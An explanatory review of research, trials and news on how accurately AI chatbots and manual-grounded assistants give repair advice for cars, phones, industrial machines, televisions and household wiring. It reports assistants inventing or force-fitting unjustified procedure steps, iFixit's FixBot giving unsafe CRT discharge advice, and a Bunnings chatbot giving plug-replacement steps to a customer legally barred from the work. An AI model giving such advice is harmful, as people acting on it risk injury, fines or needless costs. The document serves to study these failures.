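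Findings on whether AI judges favour models from their own family are less alarming. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges did so even with a scoring guide, but notes that in simple comparisons, a preference for better answers can look like bias. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a judge preferred a smaller model from its own family with how often other judges preferred that model. A Gemma judge and a Llama judge preferred theirs 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did, while a Qwen judge preferred its own 2.8 points less often.

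A bias of that size could change the order of two models with similar scores. It is unlikely to have produced the gap of 57 percentage points between GPT-5.4 and Claude on phone safety, though choosing between two answers is a different task from marking one answer safe or unsafe. Bias toward related models also cannot explain why Claude ranked below DeepSeek and Llama, since none of the three is related to the judge, GPT-5.4 mini. If the judge scored GPT-5.4 too highly, the best model's correctness was lower than 3.3 or 3.4, which strengthens the paper's main warning.

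The larger weakness is that the paper reports no check of the AI judge against a human. Rahman and colleagues accept that AI judges can be biased or miss technical details, and that human experts would add validation. A judge scoring safety without the technician's solution can only catch hazards that it recognises. Two closely related models may well miss the same things, in which case GPT-5.4 mini would pass GPT-5.4's mistakes even without being biased towards it. A technician could have resolved much of this uncertainty by marking a hundred of the answers in a few days.

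The test also covers only first replies. In a real conversation, the owner can report what happened after each step, send a photo or supply a reading, and the chatbot may then improve on a poor first answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released newer models, so the scores reflect the mistakes chatbots made in early 2026 better than the error rate of current ones.

### Trials by mechanics and journalists

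Two British companies had working mechanics read chatbot answers about cars, and both mechanics judged them favourably. FixMyCar, a garage-finding site, recruited Inderjit Matharu, a mechanic at a mobile repair business in London. He read ChatGPT's answers about a knocking noise, a smell of burning rubber and a grinding sound when changing gear. According to Garage Talk, he found the answers "broadly accurate" and saw nothing inherently inaccurate or dangerous in them. But he considered ChatGPT suitable for understanding possible causes, not for helping with a repair, and he thought untrained people should not inspect clutches or work on gearboxes.

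That limit matters because all three published prompts asked what the diagnosis "could" be. ChatGPT only had to list plausible causes, which is easier than identifying the actual cause. A sound list of five can still leave the driver with no idea which one applies.

The other trial came from Scrap Car Comparison, a vehicle-scrappage company. Auto Express' *Car-tifical intelligence?* reports that Tim Singer, a workshop manager at one of its partner garages, rated answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft Copilot for safety, legality, accuracy and helpfulness. He said the answers were much better than he had expected and contained nothing that would cause users problems. He rated ChatGPT highest. According to MotorBiscuit, the trial posed eight problems and Singer reviewed the replies in September 2025. MotorBiscuit also reports that all three chatbots struggled to value cars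 and were sometimes too optimistic about them.

One of the eight questions was whether to scrap a 2010 Renault Clio with 120,000 miles, a slipping clutch and a handbrake that had just failed the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. This is mostly a question about money, and the owner had already listed the faults. Singer was concerned that chatbots could give motorists false confidence and lead a mechanic to look in the wrong place.

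Eight questions are too few to rule out a high rate of dangerous answers. A chatbot that answered 30% of such questions dangerously would still have about a 6% chance of giving no dangerous answers in eight questions, and a 34% chance in three. Both sponsors also stood to gain from the publicity, and FixMyCar's advice to use ChatGPT to understand the problem and then see a professional suits a company that sends drivers to garages. More importantly, neither mechanic had a car in front of him, so they could judge whether an answer sounded right to an expert but not whether it would have found the fault.

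A journalist who tested ChatGPT for Jalopnik's *Please Don't Trust ChatGPT For Car Repair Advice, Or Anything, Really* got worse answers as the questions became more specific. ChatGPT correctly said that a 1974 Volkswagen Super Beetle has no coolant to change. It also correctly said that the battery of a 2005 Chrysler Sebring comes out through the wheel well, but was vague about whether clips or screws held the cover in place. The journalist then asked how to replace the lifters, small parts that help open the engine's valves, in a 1988 Jeep Comanche with the 4.0-litre engine. ChatGPT replied that the cylinder head could normally stay on, but both the factory manual and an independent one require its removal. When the journalist asked again whether the job was possible with the head in place, ChatGPT answered that it absolutely was.

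Jalopnik also gives a likely reason for the error. On Jeep's smaller 2.5-litre engine, the lifters do fit through the holes in the head, so ChatGPT may have given the right procedure for the wrong engine. In either of the mechanics' trials, the mechanic would have caught this only if they knew that engine or looked it up.

SlashGear's *Can AI Accurately Diagnose Car Problems?* describes a mechanic from the YouTube channel Royalty Auto Service using ChatGPT to diagnose a real fault in a 2016 Honda Civic, which buzzed under the bonnet but would not start. ChatGPT first suggested the starter relay, which was hard to reach. The mechanic tested the ignition switch instead, much as Breese and Heckerman's rule about favouring easy checks would recommend. ChatGPT eventually concluded that the car needed a new switch, but it had not suggested measuring the voltage on the wire that feeds the switch.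 If a blown fuse had cut that supply, a new switch would not have fixed the car. A chatbot can therefore miss a necessary test even in a conversation with a mechanic who supplies the readings.

### What drivers report

In the AmericanTrucks survey of 1,000 US drivers, 31% of those who had used AI for a vehicle repair reported a successful fix on the first try and another 33% after several attempts, which together make the 64% in the headline. A further 17% said the guidance had failed to produce a fix. ConsumerAffairs' *More drivers are using AI for car repairs* says the advice "failed entirely", which is a slightly stronger claim. The published figures do not account for the remaining 19%.

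The rates for each generation suggest that about 450 of the 1,000 drivers had used AI for a repair, so the sample is large enough to show that many people were satisfied. But a fix after several attempts can include parts that the car did not need. An owner who paid for a new starter when the cable was only loose, as could happen with the General Motors trucks, would report a success. The survey cannot detect this, or a repair that fails a month later. It also doesn't show how the same drivers would have done with a search engine and a video.

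The jobs were also easier than most of those in the Reddit test. Drivers who did their own repairs used AI most often for dashboard lights and error codes or for routine maintenance, such as changing oil. An error code gives the chatbot evidence that a vague description lacks, and routine maintenance needs no diagnosis. For the Reddit test, Rahman and colleagues favoured posts with a lot of discussion, which probably gave them an unusual number of puzzling or disputed faults.

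These results are compatible. Chatbots are good at listing likely causes of a common problem and explaining simple jobs, but much less reliable at choosing among causes or giving the exact procedure for a specific model. Matharu reached nearly the same conclusion after reading a handful of answers. But the 64% is weak evidence about accuracy, and neither it nor the mechanics' approval should reassure someone about to open a phone battery or copy files off a failing drive.

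### Tests on industrial equipment

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of an AI judge, because a computer can compare the chosen option with the right one. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) used this method for industrial maintenance in *DiagnosticIQ*. They began with 118 rules that engineers had written for equipment such as air handlers, chillers and boilers. Each rule links sensor conditions, such as a temperature that stays too high for two hours, to what a technician should inspect. They turned these rules into 6,690 questions, most of which ask for the best action after a rule has raised an alarm.

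Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%, averaged so that each type of equipment counted equally. These differences are too small to rank the three models, whereas GPT-5.4 was well ahead of the other two in the Reddit test. The models may have similar maintenance knowledge but write their answers differently, including how many warnings they add. The comparison is rough, though, and Rahman and colleagues don't specify which Claude 4.6 they used. In the industrial test, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.8%, almost nine points below Opus.

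Nine practitioners who tried a sample of the questions averaged 45%. Leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that none of the practitioners got right. This counts in the models' favour but doesn't show that they are better technicians, because the right answer was whatever the engineers' rule listed and the practitioners had no machine to inspect. A simple program that picked the option whose wording most resembled the question scored 53%.

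Other versions of the test were less flattering to the models:

- With ten options instead of four, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 59.8%.
- Rewriting the sensor conditions in ordinary prose, which is closer to how people type, cost 17 models an average of 4.2 points.
- When De Silva and colleagues changed the wording and order of the ten-option questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on both versions only 48% of the time.

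One experiment reversed the conditions in the questions, so that a reading above a limit became a reading below it. This made the original repair wrong, and the correct choice was a new option, "None of the above". Claude Opus 4.6 kept its old answer 63% of the time. None of the eight models in this experiment chose the new option on more than 24% of the questions. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising the general shape of a rule than on evaluating its conditions. A chatbot may therefore recommend the usual repair for an alarm even when the reading in a technician's question rules it out.

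### Heating and wiring

Chatbot answers about household repairs have been tested much less, although people already use chatbots for these repairs. HomeServe, which sells home repair services, reports in *Over 12 million UK adults rely on AI* that 23% of the British adults surveyed had used AI to research instructions for home maintenance or repairs.

The industrial test covers some heating equipment, but in large buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning and found no study that used language models to detect faults in heat pumps. None of the fault-diagnosis work had reached the pilot stage in a working building. The review warns that models trained on faults in chillers and air handlers could give plausible but physically wrong explanations for a heat pump. For example, a heat pump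 periodically runs in reverse to melt ice, and a model trained only on chillers might label this a fault.

*ElecSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested models on wiring, asking whether an operation was safe for a particular microcontroller board, a small programmable circuit board popular with hobbyists. The right answer often depends on the exact board. A 9-volt supply suits the power input of an Arduino Due, which accepts 6 to 16 volts, but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of an Arduino MKR WiFi 1010. The models had to choose between "safe", "hazardous" and "cannot determine". The last was correct when the question left out a decisive fact, such as the voltage.

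The six models averaged 41% when given only the board's name and 52% when also given the maker's limits. The best result under any condition was 69.5%, while answering "hazardous" every time would have scored 48%. Even the best set-up was unreliable when a value was close to the limit or a decisive fact was missing. The models were small ones that anyone can download, far weaker than the leading commercial chatbots. Low-voltage boards are also a poor guide to mains wiring, where a mistake can kill.

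Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of the models' explanations against the makers' documents. Only 29 of the 216 explanations met all the criteria for applying the limits properly, and the most common failure was relying on the wrong limit. Some of the correct verdicts therefore came with a wrong reason, which a user could apply to the next board.

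## Assistants tied to the manual and the wrong step that is really in it

Most of the models in these tests answered from what they had learned in training. Companies that build repair assistants usually have them draw on the machine's service documentation, which prevents many invented parts and figures. But the assistant can still choose a step that has nothing to do with the fault, and a practitioner who looks it up will find it in the manual.

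### From the question to the page

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds passages that resemble the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant of this kind that they built for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. They cite research in which aircraft technicians spent 20% to 40% of their time looking for information in manuals. Keyword search often fails because makers use different names for the same part, such as "washer" and "spacer".

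Before anyone asks a question, a model turns an image of each manual page into lists of numbers, one for each small patch of the page. Working from images keeps the diagrams and tables, which earlier aircraft assistants could not search. When a technician types a question, the program turns each word into numbers in the same way. It then finds the patch on each page that best matches each word and combines these matches into a score for the page. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reads the five pages with the highest scores and writes the answer. An assistant can also cite the page so that the technician can check it.

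To test the assistant, Ha and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 400 questions from the manual. Two maintenance researchers and two certified technicians reviewed the questions. The five pages the assistant retrieved included the right one for 93.37% of the questions. Finding the pages and writing an answer took about 17 seconds and cost less than one US cent.

That would save a technician a lot of time, but for about one question in 15, GPT-4.1 did not receive the right page. The share could be higher in a real hangar, since questions a model writes from a manual tend to share the manual's wording. The written answers were on average 87.20% similar in meaning to the reference answers, but this does not mean that 87% were right, because two sentences can be rated almost the same in meaning and still give different torque figures.

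When the search finds the right page, grounding largely solves the problem of rare specifications, because the model can copy a figure such as 12.0 newton-metres from a single General Motors bulletin instead of having to reproduce it from memory. A developer can also replace an outdated bulletin without retraining the model. The gain may still be modest, as it was when Yang and colleagues gave models the manufacturers' limits for circuit boards.

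*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traces the remaining errors mainly to the search missing the answer or the model not using an answer the search found. In pilot runs, a third of one commercial product's failures were cases where it declined to answer even though the search had found the answer. A developer who sees only the final score can't tell whether to improve the search or the model.

The search can go wrong because of how someone phrases a question. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant for technical support at a government agency. Its developers replayed a real incident whose solution was in an old support ticket. One part of the search ranked the ticket first or second. But the question contained procedural words, so a rule favouring manuals moved eight manual passages above the ticket, and the assistant's answer never mentioned it. The developers' synthetic tests had missed this fault.

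An answer can also be too general to use. In an example from *Less Is More* (2026), answering a question about a photo of an engine connector required evidence from two vehicle manuals. The correct answer included the petrol engine's 94-pin connector and the injector labels for particular cylinders. The assistant gave generic text about engine computers instead.

### Reports that the flowchart does not cover

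All of these questions had an answer in the documentation. *DIAGFLOWBENCH* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the documentation has no answer. The whole procedure was in the prompt, so a failed search could not cause an error.

They treat a diagnostic flowchart as a graph. Each step is a node, and each arrow between steps is an edge labelled with the observation that justifies following it. A report o is off-procedure at the current step v when it does not entail the label ℓ(e) of any edge e that leaves v. No step in the chart is then a correct answer.

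An invented chart for a car that does not crank has four steps:

1. Measure the battery voltage while someone turns the key. If it is below 9.6 volts, go to step 2. If it is 9.6 volts or more, go to step 3.
2. Charge the battery and test it again. The procedure ends here.
3. Measure the voltage lost along the starter cable. If it is more than 200 millivolts, go to step 4.
4. Replace the starter cable. The procedure ends here.

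Suppose the practitioner is at step 1 and reports 11 volts. This matches the edge to step 3, so the correct next step is to measure the loss along the cable. Now suppose the practitioner reports only that the starter cable got hot. Neither edge leaving step 1 involves heat, so the report is off-procedure. The table shows three possible replies.

| Assistant's reply to the hot cable | Outcome | Reason |
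|---|---|---|
| Reset the cable's thermal cut-out | Fabrication | The chart has no such step |
| Replace the starter cable | Forced mapping | Step 4 exists, but only a loss above 200 millivolts leads to it |
| The chart does not cover a hot cable, so stop turning the key and ask a mechanic | Correct abstention | The reply names no step and refers the case to someone else |

A jammed starter can draw enough current to heat a sound cable, and a new cable would then get just as hot. Replacing the cable still sounds sensible, because a hot cable may well be bad.

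Even an ordinary report can be off-procedure. For example, the invented chart has no edge for a cable that passes the test in step 3, so it does not cover a reading of 150 millivolts.

### How the test worked

Gil de Avalle and colleagues took 50 flowcharts, each with 7 to 60 steps, from the maintenance documentation of one consumer manufacturer. The flowcharts cover faults such as drifting conveyor belts and robots that misplace parts. The researchers removed identifying details, and experts at the company confirmed that the diagnostic logic was unchanged.

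Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote what a machine operator might report at each step along a path through the chart. A second version of each script had the typos and abbreviations of a technician typing in a hurry. The researchers copied each conversation and inserted an average of about two off-procedure reports into the copy. After automatic checks and a review by two people, they had 838 pairs, or 1,676 conversations, with 1,654 off-procedure reports.

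About half of these reports described "coverage gaps", symptoms for which the chart was meant to have no branch. In one, the assistant asks the operator to inspect incoming parts for burrs, and the operator mentions a new scoring mark on a guide rail. Another 30% described faults outside the current step's branches, such as a crack in the insert that holds a part. The remaining 20% were unrelated questions, such as where to find the updated lockout-tagout procedures, which keep a machine disconnected from power while people work on it.

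Claude Haiku 4.5 classified the replies to the off-procedure reports. On a sample of 100, it agreed with the human labels almost as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### What the ten models did

The first column of figures in the table covers ordinary reports in the conversations without interruptions. The next three cover the off-procedure reports. The last shows how often a model named the correct next step on the turn after a fabrication or forced mapping.

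| Model | Correct next step | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct abstention | Correct next step after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
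| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

The models rarely invented a step, but they often chose a real one without good reason. GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest fabrication rate but still force-mapped 43.1% of the off-procedure reports to real steps, so a company that measures only fabrication could wrongly think it safe. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. The small Mistral model abstained correctly slightly more often than the much larger Qwen3 235B, and Llama 3.3 did better than both of its successors. Qwen3 30B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did worst.

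Gil de Avalle and colleagues conclude that grounding keeps models from inventing steps. This is plausible, but every model they tested had the chart, so the results cannot show how much of the low fabrication rate is due to grounding.

Some models also failed to detect when the procedure had ended. GPT-4o Mini detected the end only 38.8% of the time, so an operator who relied on it could keep testing a machine after reaching the documented fix.

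A model that normally named the correct step at least 70% of the time did so in only 1.0% to 9.1% of cases on the turn after a mistake. Part of this drop may come from the script, in which the operator continues along the original path whatever the model replies, whereas a real operator would object to the wrong advice or follow it. In the invented chart, a model that responds to the hot cable by moving on to step 3 would next need a reading from the cable. The scripted operator would instead supply the battery voltage from step 1, and the model might then go one step too far.

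The paper also doesn't report how often models named the right step after a correct abstention. It reports only that they abstained needlessly on that turn at most 0.5% of the time. The interruption itself may therefore account for some of the fall.

An early wrong answer may make later ones worse. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found that models abstained less often when the conversation already contained a confident answer from the assistant. When the evidence was neutral, the abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 6.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A repair assistant that has given one unsupported step may be less likely to say that the manual doesn't answer the next question.

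### Why a source check misses the error

A common safeguard against hallucination is a program that compares each step in an answer with the manual and rejects any it can't find there. For the hot cable, it would reject the thermal cut-out but accept "replace the starter cable", which is step 4 in the manual. Citations have the same weakness, since the page and instruction they point to are real. Gil de Avalle and colleagues suggest that this creates an "illusion of authority", though no practitioners took part in their test.

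To catch forced mapping, a check would have to track the current step and test whether the practitioner had reported the observation that leads to the new one. In the example, it would search for a loss of more than 200 millivolts and find no such reading. Ordinary software can do this with numbers. Free text is harder, because the check has to determine whether "it wanders a bit" means the same as "belt off centre". Gil de Avalle and colleagues warn against relying on another language model alone for this, since it could also misinterpret the wording.

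Wording seems to matter. In all ten models, forced mapping was most common for coverage gaps and least common for unrelated questions. GPT-OSS 120B force-mapped 59.2% of the coverage gaps but 0.6% of the unrelated questions. Gil de Avalle and colleagues infer that the shared vocabulary causes the error, so the words "starter cable" in a report would lead the model to the step that contains them. If they are right, a practitioner who has learned the manual's terms runs a greater risk than one who describes the problem in everyday language.

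The evidence for this is indirect because the paper compares the three kinds of report without measuring how many words each one shares with the chart. The kinds also differ in other ways. For example, a new symptom calls for some diagnostic step, unlike a question about where to find a document.

Another explanation is that some of the forced mappings in the results may have been sensible jumps to another branch of the chart. The model that wrote the reports and the model that checked them were given only the current step and the edges leaving it, so a report could fit a step elsewhere in the chart. The models being tested were told to withhold a step only if the observation matched nothing in the whole chart. Such jumps would be most likely in reports about the machine, which have the highest rates.

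### What a different prompt changed

The prompt told the models to suggest exactly one next action, which had to be a step in the chart, but a later rule told them to suggest no step if the observation matched none. To find out how much of the error came from this conflict, Gil de Avalle and colleagues rewrote the prompt as a choice between suggesting a step and abstaining. They tried the new prompt only on the models with the three highest rates of correct abstention: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 3.3 70B.

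Forced mapping fell by 6.7 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model, and correct abstention rose to between 87.0% and 89.1%. But the models still force-mapped 9.0% to 11.6% of the off-procedure reports. This rate could be much higher for models such as Qwen3 30B, which the experiment left out. The result resembles Moon's finding that explicitly inviting a model to abstain changes its behavior but doesn't make it reliable.

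Gil de Avalle and colleagues do not consider the new prompt fit for real use because, they argue, the improvement does not make up for the diagnostic instructions it drops. This seems too pessimistic, because the new prompt still includes instructions to give one next step, follow the edges and stop at the end. The main gap is that they tested it only on off-procedure reports. It may have made the models abstain on reports that the chart does cover, and a developer would need to measure that before using it. For Nemotron, the change cut forced mapping from 22.1% to 11.6%, which would be well worth having if the drawbacks were small.

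### How far the results apply

Gil de Avalle and colleagues had no records from a working assistant, so every conversation in the test is synthetic. Real operators may phrase their reports differently, which could raise or lower the rates if shared wording causes forced mapping. All the flowcharts came from one manufacturer, and all the conversations were in English. Companies often search a large library for the right procedure, which adds search errors to those in the table.

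Mistakes by the AI judge are a smaller concern. Most of its disagreements with people were about whether a loosely worded reply counted as naming a step. In the researchers' worst-case calculation, these mistakes would change the forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points for Qwen3 30B and by less than 4 points for eight of the ten models, and the ranking would stay the same.

The choice of models is a bigger limitation. Most are small or older, and none is among the strongest now available. There appears to be no published test of forced mapping on the current leading models.

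The nearest test of larger models is Wang, Yang and colleagues' *JFTA-Bench* (2026). It uses 126 fault trees, which are charts of a failure's possible causes, averaging 140 nodes each. The model receives the whole tree and questions a simulated user, who gives vague answers and at one point corrects an earlier statement. It passes only if it finds every fault within a limited number of turns. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 53.76% of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the best open model, passed 41.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute most failures to poor planning. Every fault was in the tree, so the test shows that models can go wrong while following a documented procedure, but not how they handle a report that the procedure doesn't cover.

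De Silva and colleagues' test of industrial alarms is closer to forced mapping, because Claude Opus 4.6 usually kept the same repair after they reversed the conditions that called for it. Claude Opus 4.6 is far stronger than most of the models in the flowchart test, so the problem is probably not limited to small models.

Some newer models may well do better, but guessing rates in Artificial Analysis's test varied so widely that a company can't assume a recent model will abstain when it should. *RAGAL* recommends choosing a model for this kind of assistant by how it abstains, not by its general benchmark scores.

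### FixBot and its first reviewers

iFixit, which publishes free repair guides and sells parts and tools, launched a grounded assistant called FixBot in December 2025. According to iFixit's *Introducing FixBot*, it identifies the device, asks questions about the fault, and searches the company's library before answering. The library includes 125,000 repair guides, a question-and-answer forum and a large collection of manuals in PDF form. iFixit says that it tests FixBot on thousands of real repair questions, but the announcement gives no results.

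iFixit promises in its announcement that FixBot won't tell anyone to cut a blue wire that isn't there, which is a promise about fabricated instructions. iFixit also admits that the assistant makes mistakes and that it does not have a guide for every machine. When there is no guide, FixBot uses manufacturers' documents, web searches and information from similar models. Similar models can be misleading, as with the two Jeep engines that ChatGPT apparently confused.

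Even iFixit's advertising shows an assistant going straight from symptom to repair. In an example from iFixit's *Meet FixBot, Your AI Repair Helper*, a user reports that an iPhone 15 is slow and sometimes shuts off. FixBot runs one search and replies that the user needs a new battery. The diagnosis may be right, but FixBot does not ask the user to check the battery's condition, which is shown in the phone's settings.

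Hollister's *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*, a review for the technology site The Verge, covers three repairs. The easiest was on a Nintendo 64, for which iFixit already had a guide. FixBot mostly repeated the guide, but left out the instruction to remove the two front feet before turning the console over, and the feet fell out. When the case would not close afterwards, FixBot made several wrong suggestions before it told Hollister to line up the power button with the switch inside. Google's Gemini had suggested this the first time he asked.

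His old Sony television was much more dangerous. A cathode-ray tube can hold a lethal charge after someone unplugs the set. FixBot warned him to be careful, but then told him to discharge the anode, the tube's high-voltage terminal, before opening the case, which is impossible because the anode is inside. FixBot also suggested pushing a tool under the anode's rubber cap. Andy King, who founded the website CRT Database, told Hollister that the caps on sets of this type are glued in place and break easily. He recommended unplugging the set and leaving it for a long time to lose its charge.

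iFixit then added the factory service manual to its library. In a second conversation, FixBot gave the safer advice about the charge, but its diagnosis was still wrong. It told Hollister to take out the main circuit board and re-melt the solder joints of the power circuit, which is not on that board. The actual fault was a broken power cord, and the set came on when he nudged it. FixBot did not ask about the cord until he mentioned it. Even after agreeing that he should replace it, FixBot kept recommending the soldering. It also saw signs of a cracked joint in a photo of joints that King considered fine.

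Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, told Hollister that the manual was probably written for skilled technicians who would already have ruled out something as simple as the cord. If so, the procedure didn't cover the fault, and FixBot responded with the kind of work that a service manual describes. This is close to forced mapping, although FixBot's claim about which board held the power circuit was simply false. Wiens said that iFixit's own troubleshooting guides start with the power cable, so such a guide might have prevented the error.

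The third repair was a heat pump that gave too little heat. FixBot gave a long list of suggestions, including cleaning the filters, which other chatbots also suggested and which seemed to solve the problem. Before telling FixBot this, Hollister gave it the exact model and the colour of the status light, as it had also suggested. FixBot then worked through other possible faults and told him to call a technician, without asking whether he had cleaned the filters. Calling a technician is often the safest advice, but here Hollister could have paid for a visit he did not need.

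Three repairs at launch are too few to establish an error rate, and other users had better results. *I repaired my car and home appliance with iFixIt's new AI app* is a favourable review of the same app. Wiens told Hollister that FixBot had assisted with 15,000 successful repairs during testing, but the review does not give the number that failed.

iFixit responded to Hollister's review by labelling the voice mode as an early version. By July 2026, according to iFixit's *FixBot Pro*, voice was available only to paying users, and the company still called it experimental. Free users could send 14 messages a day. iFixit had also added plans for repair businesses, which can connect FixBot to their own manuals and internal documents.

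That could help with missing guides, since a workshop probably has documents that iFixit lacks, but only paying users can upload a manual themselves. iFixit's *How to Use FixBot* explains that a user can also select the exact device before asking a question and rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. But neither help page gives an accuracy figure or describes a check that a recommended step fits the reported symptom, and Hollister's television shows that the right manual does not guarantee the right diagnosis.

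## How wrong advice reaches the person doing the repair

Hollister had an expert to ask about FixBot's advice on his television. Many people have no expert to ask before they act on a chatbot's answer, and some get the answer second-hand from a customer, a colleague or a search page. Documented cases are scarce and mostly minor, and few include the chatbot's exact words, but they show where someone could have caught the error.

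### Owners who ask for themselves

The day after Sarah Novak and her husband replaced a broken sun visor in her 2020 Chevrolet Tahoe, the car powered on briefly, flashed its warning lights and then would not start, according to Motor1's *Don't Use ChatGPT for Anything*. Her husband disconnected the battery, a common way to reset a car's electronics, but this didn't help. The couple then asked ChatGPT, which suggested that disturbing the wiring in some General Motors vehicles can stop the control modules, the car's small built-in computers, from communicating. They followed its suggestions, but the Tahoe still would not start, and Novak posted a video asking mechanics for help.

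ChatGPT did not cause this fault, and its explanation may well have been right. Motor1 gives much the same explanation, that a pinched wire or loose connector near the visor led a module to block the engine from starting. But the couple had no test to confirm it. A technician would read the stored fault codes with a scan tool before touching the wiring, then inspect the area around the visor. Some modules keep their codes when the battery is disconnected, so an owner without a scan tool could repair the wire and find that the car still won't start. The owner might then conclude that the wire was never the problem.

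A chatbot can also raise a false alarm. An audio enthusiast in Indiana had a power cord with three contacts and a device with a two-pin inlet. His dealer, Sound Approach, told him they were safe to use together, but a chatbot told him they weren't. He then asked the manufacturer, Wireworld, which agreed with the dealer, according to Headphonesty's *Audiophile Almost Ruins His System’s Sound Quality Thanks to Bad AI Advice*. The device was double-insulated, so it needed no earth connection and the cord's third contact went unused.

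The dealer is the source of this story. The "ruin" in the headline would have been a plainer cord, and Headphonesty concedes that many listeners would not hear the effect. Given two conflicting answers, the customer sensibly asked the company that could settle the question. Believing the chatbot would have done him little harm, but people who get many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

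Aviva's *AI meets DIY* (2026) gives some idea of how often owners run into trouble. The insurer commissioned a survey of 2,002 British adults in late 2025. Half had used AI for help with home repairs or installations. Of these, 70% completed the job and 7% could not. The jobs included fixing a boiler (11%) and repairing or replacing a fuse box or circuit breaker (8%).

Aviva presents the figures for each job as shares of all Britons, which can't be right because the total for plumbing is 58% and only 50% had used AI at all. The figures are presumably shares of AI users. In that case, about 80 people in the sample, or 4% of adults, had worked on a fuse box with AI's help. Nationally that would be about two million people, which is hard to believe. A few dozen careless answers would be enough to inflate the figure.

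Aviva reports that 13% spent between £250 and £499 on fixing failed attempts, but does not say 13% of whom. If it means the people who could not complete the job, that is about nine people.

Chatbot advice can also cause harm by wrongly suggesting that a problem can wait, even if it contains no repair steps. Woo reports in *Home Repair Advice from AI Cuts Costs 47%, Experts Warn of Risks* that about a quarter of respondents to a survey by Guardian Service, an American insurer, delayed calling an expert when AI labelled a problem "non-urgent". Another 22% acted on AI's suggestions without consulting a professional. The delays may matter more, because someone who believes that a damp patch can wait may not look at it again until the ceiling sags, whereas someone who tries a repair at least looks at the problem. Tests that score the steps in an answer would miss this unless they also checked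 whether the chatbot had judged the urgency correctly.

### The Bunnings extension cord

In late 2025, a customer in Queensland, Australia, asked the chatbot of the hardware chain Bunnings how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot gave six steps. Booth explains in the trade site Internet Retailing that only a licensed electrician may legally do this job in Queensland.

Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists replacing the plug on an extension lead as electrical work, alongside installing a new power point. An unlicensed person who does it risks a penalty of up to 40,000 Australian dollars. If the work exposes someone to a risk of death or serious injury, the maximum rises to 600,000 dollars or five years in prison.

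The six steps may have been technically sound, since the news reports identify no mistake in them. The complaint was that the chatbot gave them to an unlicensed customer in Queensland. Householders in Britain may change a plug themselves, and Aviva lists this among the ten most common jobs people do with AI's help. An electrician who marked the answer for accuracy, as Rahman and colleagues' judge marked answers about phones, could have given it full marks.

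The right answer depended on where the customer lived and whether they held a licence, and the question included neither fact. The chatbot could have asked, or given an answer that was safe in either case. For example, the Government of Western Australia's *What you find may shock you* advises people to stop using a damaged cord, then replace it or contact a licensed electrician. This advice would also have suited the shop's business, since it sells extension cords.

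The restriction has a practical reason, since the obvious way for the customer to check the repair would miss the most dangerous mistake. If the customer follows the steps but leaves the earth wire loose inside the new plug, a lamp on the end of the cord will still light up, so the repair will seem to have worked. The loose wire matters only when a metal appliance develops a fault, because its case can then become live and stay live. The Queensland Government says the danger of unlicensed work in general often becomes evident only when something else goes wrong.

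Bunnings Workshop, the company's own DIY site, already carried the regulator's list of electrical work, which included this job, but the chatbot failed to use that information. The reports do not explain how the chatbot produced its answer, but a program that searches for text resembling "replace the plug" could easily find instructions and miss a page about licences.

This customer apparently did not get the warning that customers in a shop get. Retailers must put up a sign beside electrical equipment that only a licensed person may install, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Don't DIY warning signs*. Examples include plugs and cord extension sockets, although some versions may be exempt. The duty also covers online sales, but it applies to selling the part, and the chatbot was giving advice.

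Bunnings' chief information officer, Gen Elliott, said the company responded immediately by strengthening its safeguards so that the chatbot would refer any request about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. Bunnings also placed a notice above the chat box that describes the chatbot's advice as general and directs people to a tradesperson for such work. Booth quotes a spokesperson as saying that a small risk of incorrect answers remains.

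The referral is a much better measure than the notice. It is a form of abstention, and it can protect a customer who reads only the reply. The notice only helps people who already know that changing a plug is licensed work, and someone who asks a shop how to do it may well not know that. But a referral rule can be too broad. The Queensland Government does not regard replacing a washing machine's drive belt as electrical work, so a chatbot that referred every washing-machine question to an electrician would cost customers money for no legal reason.

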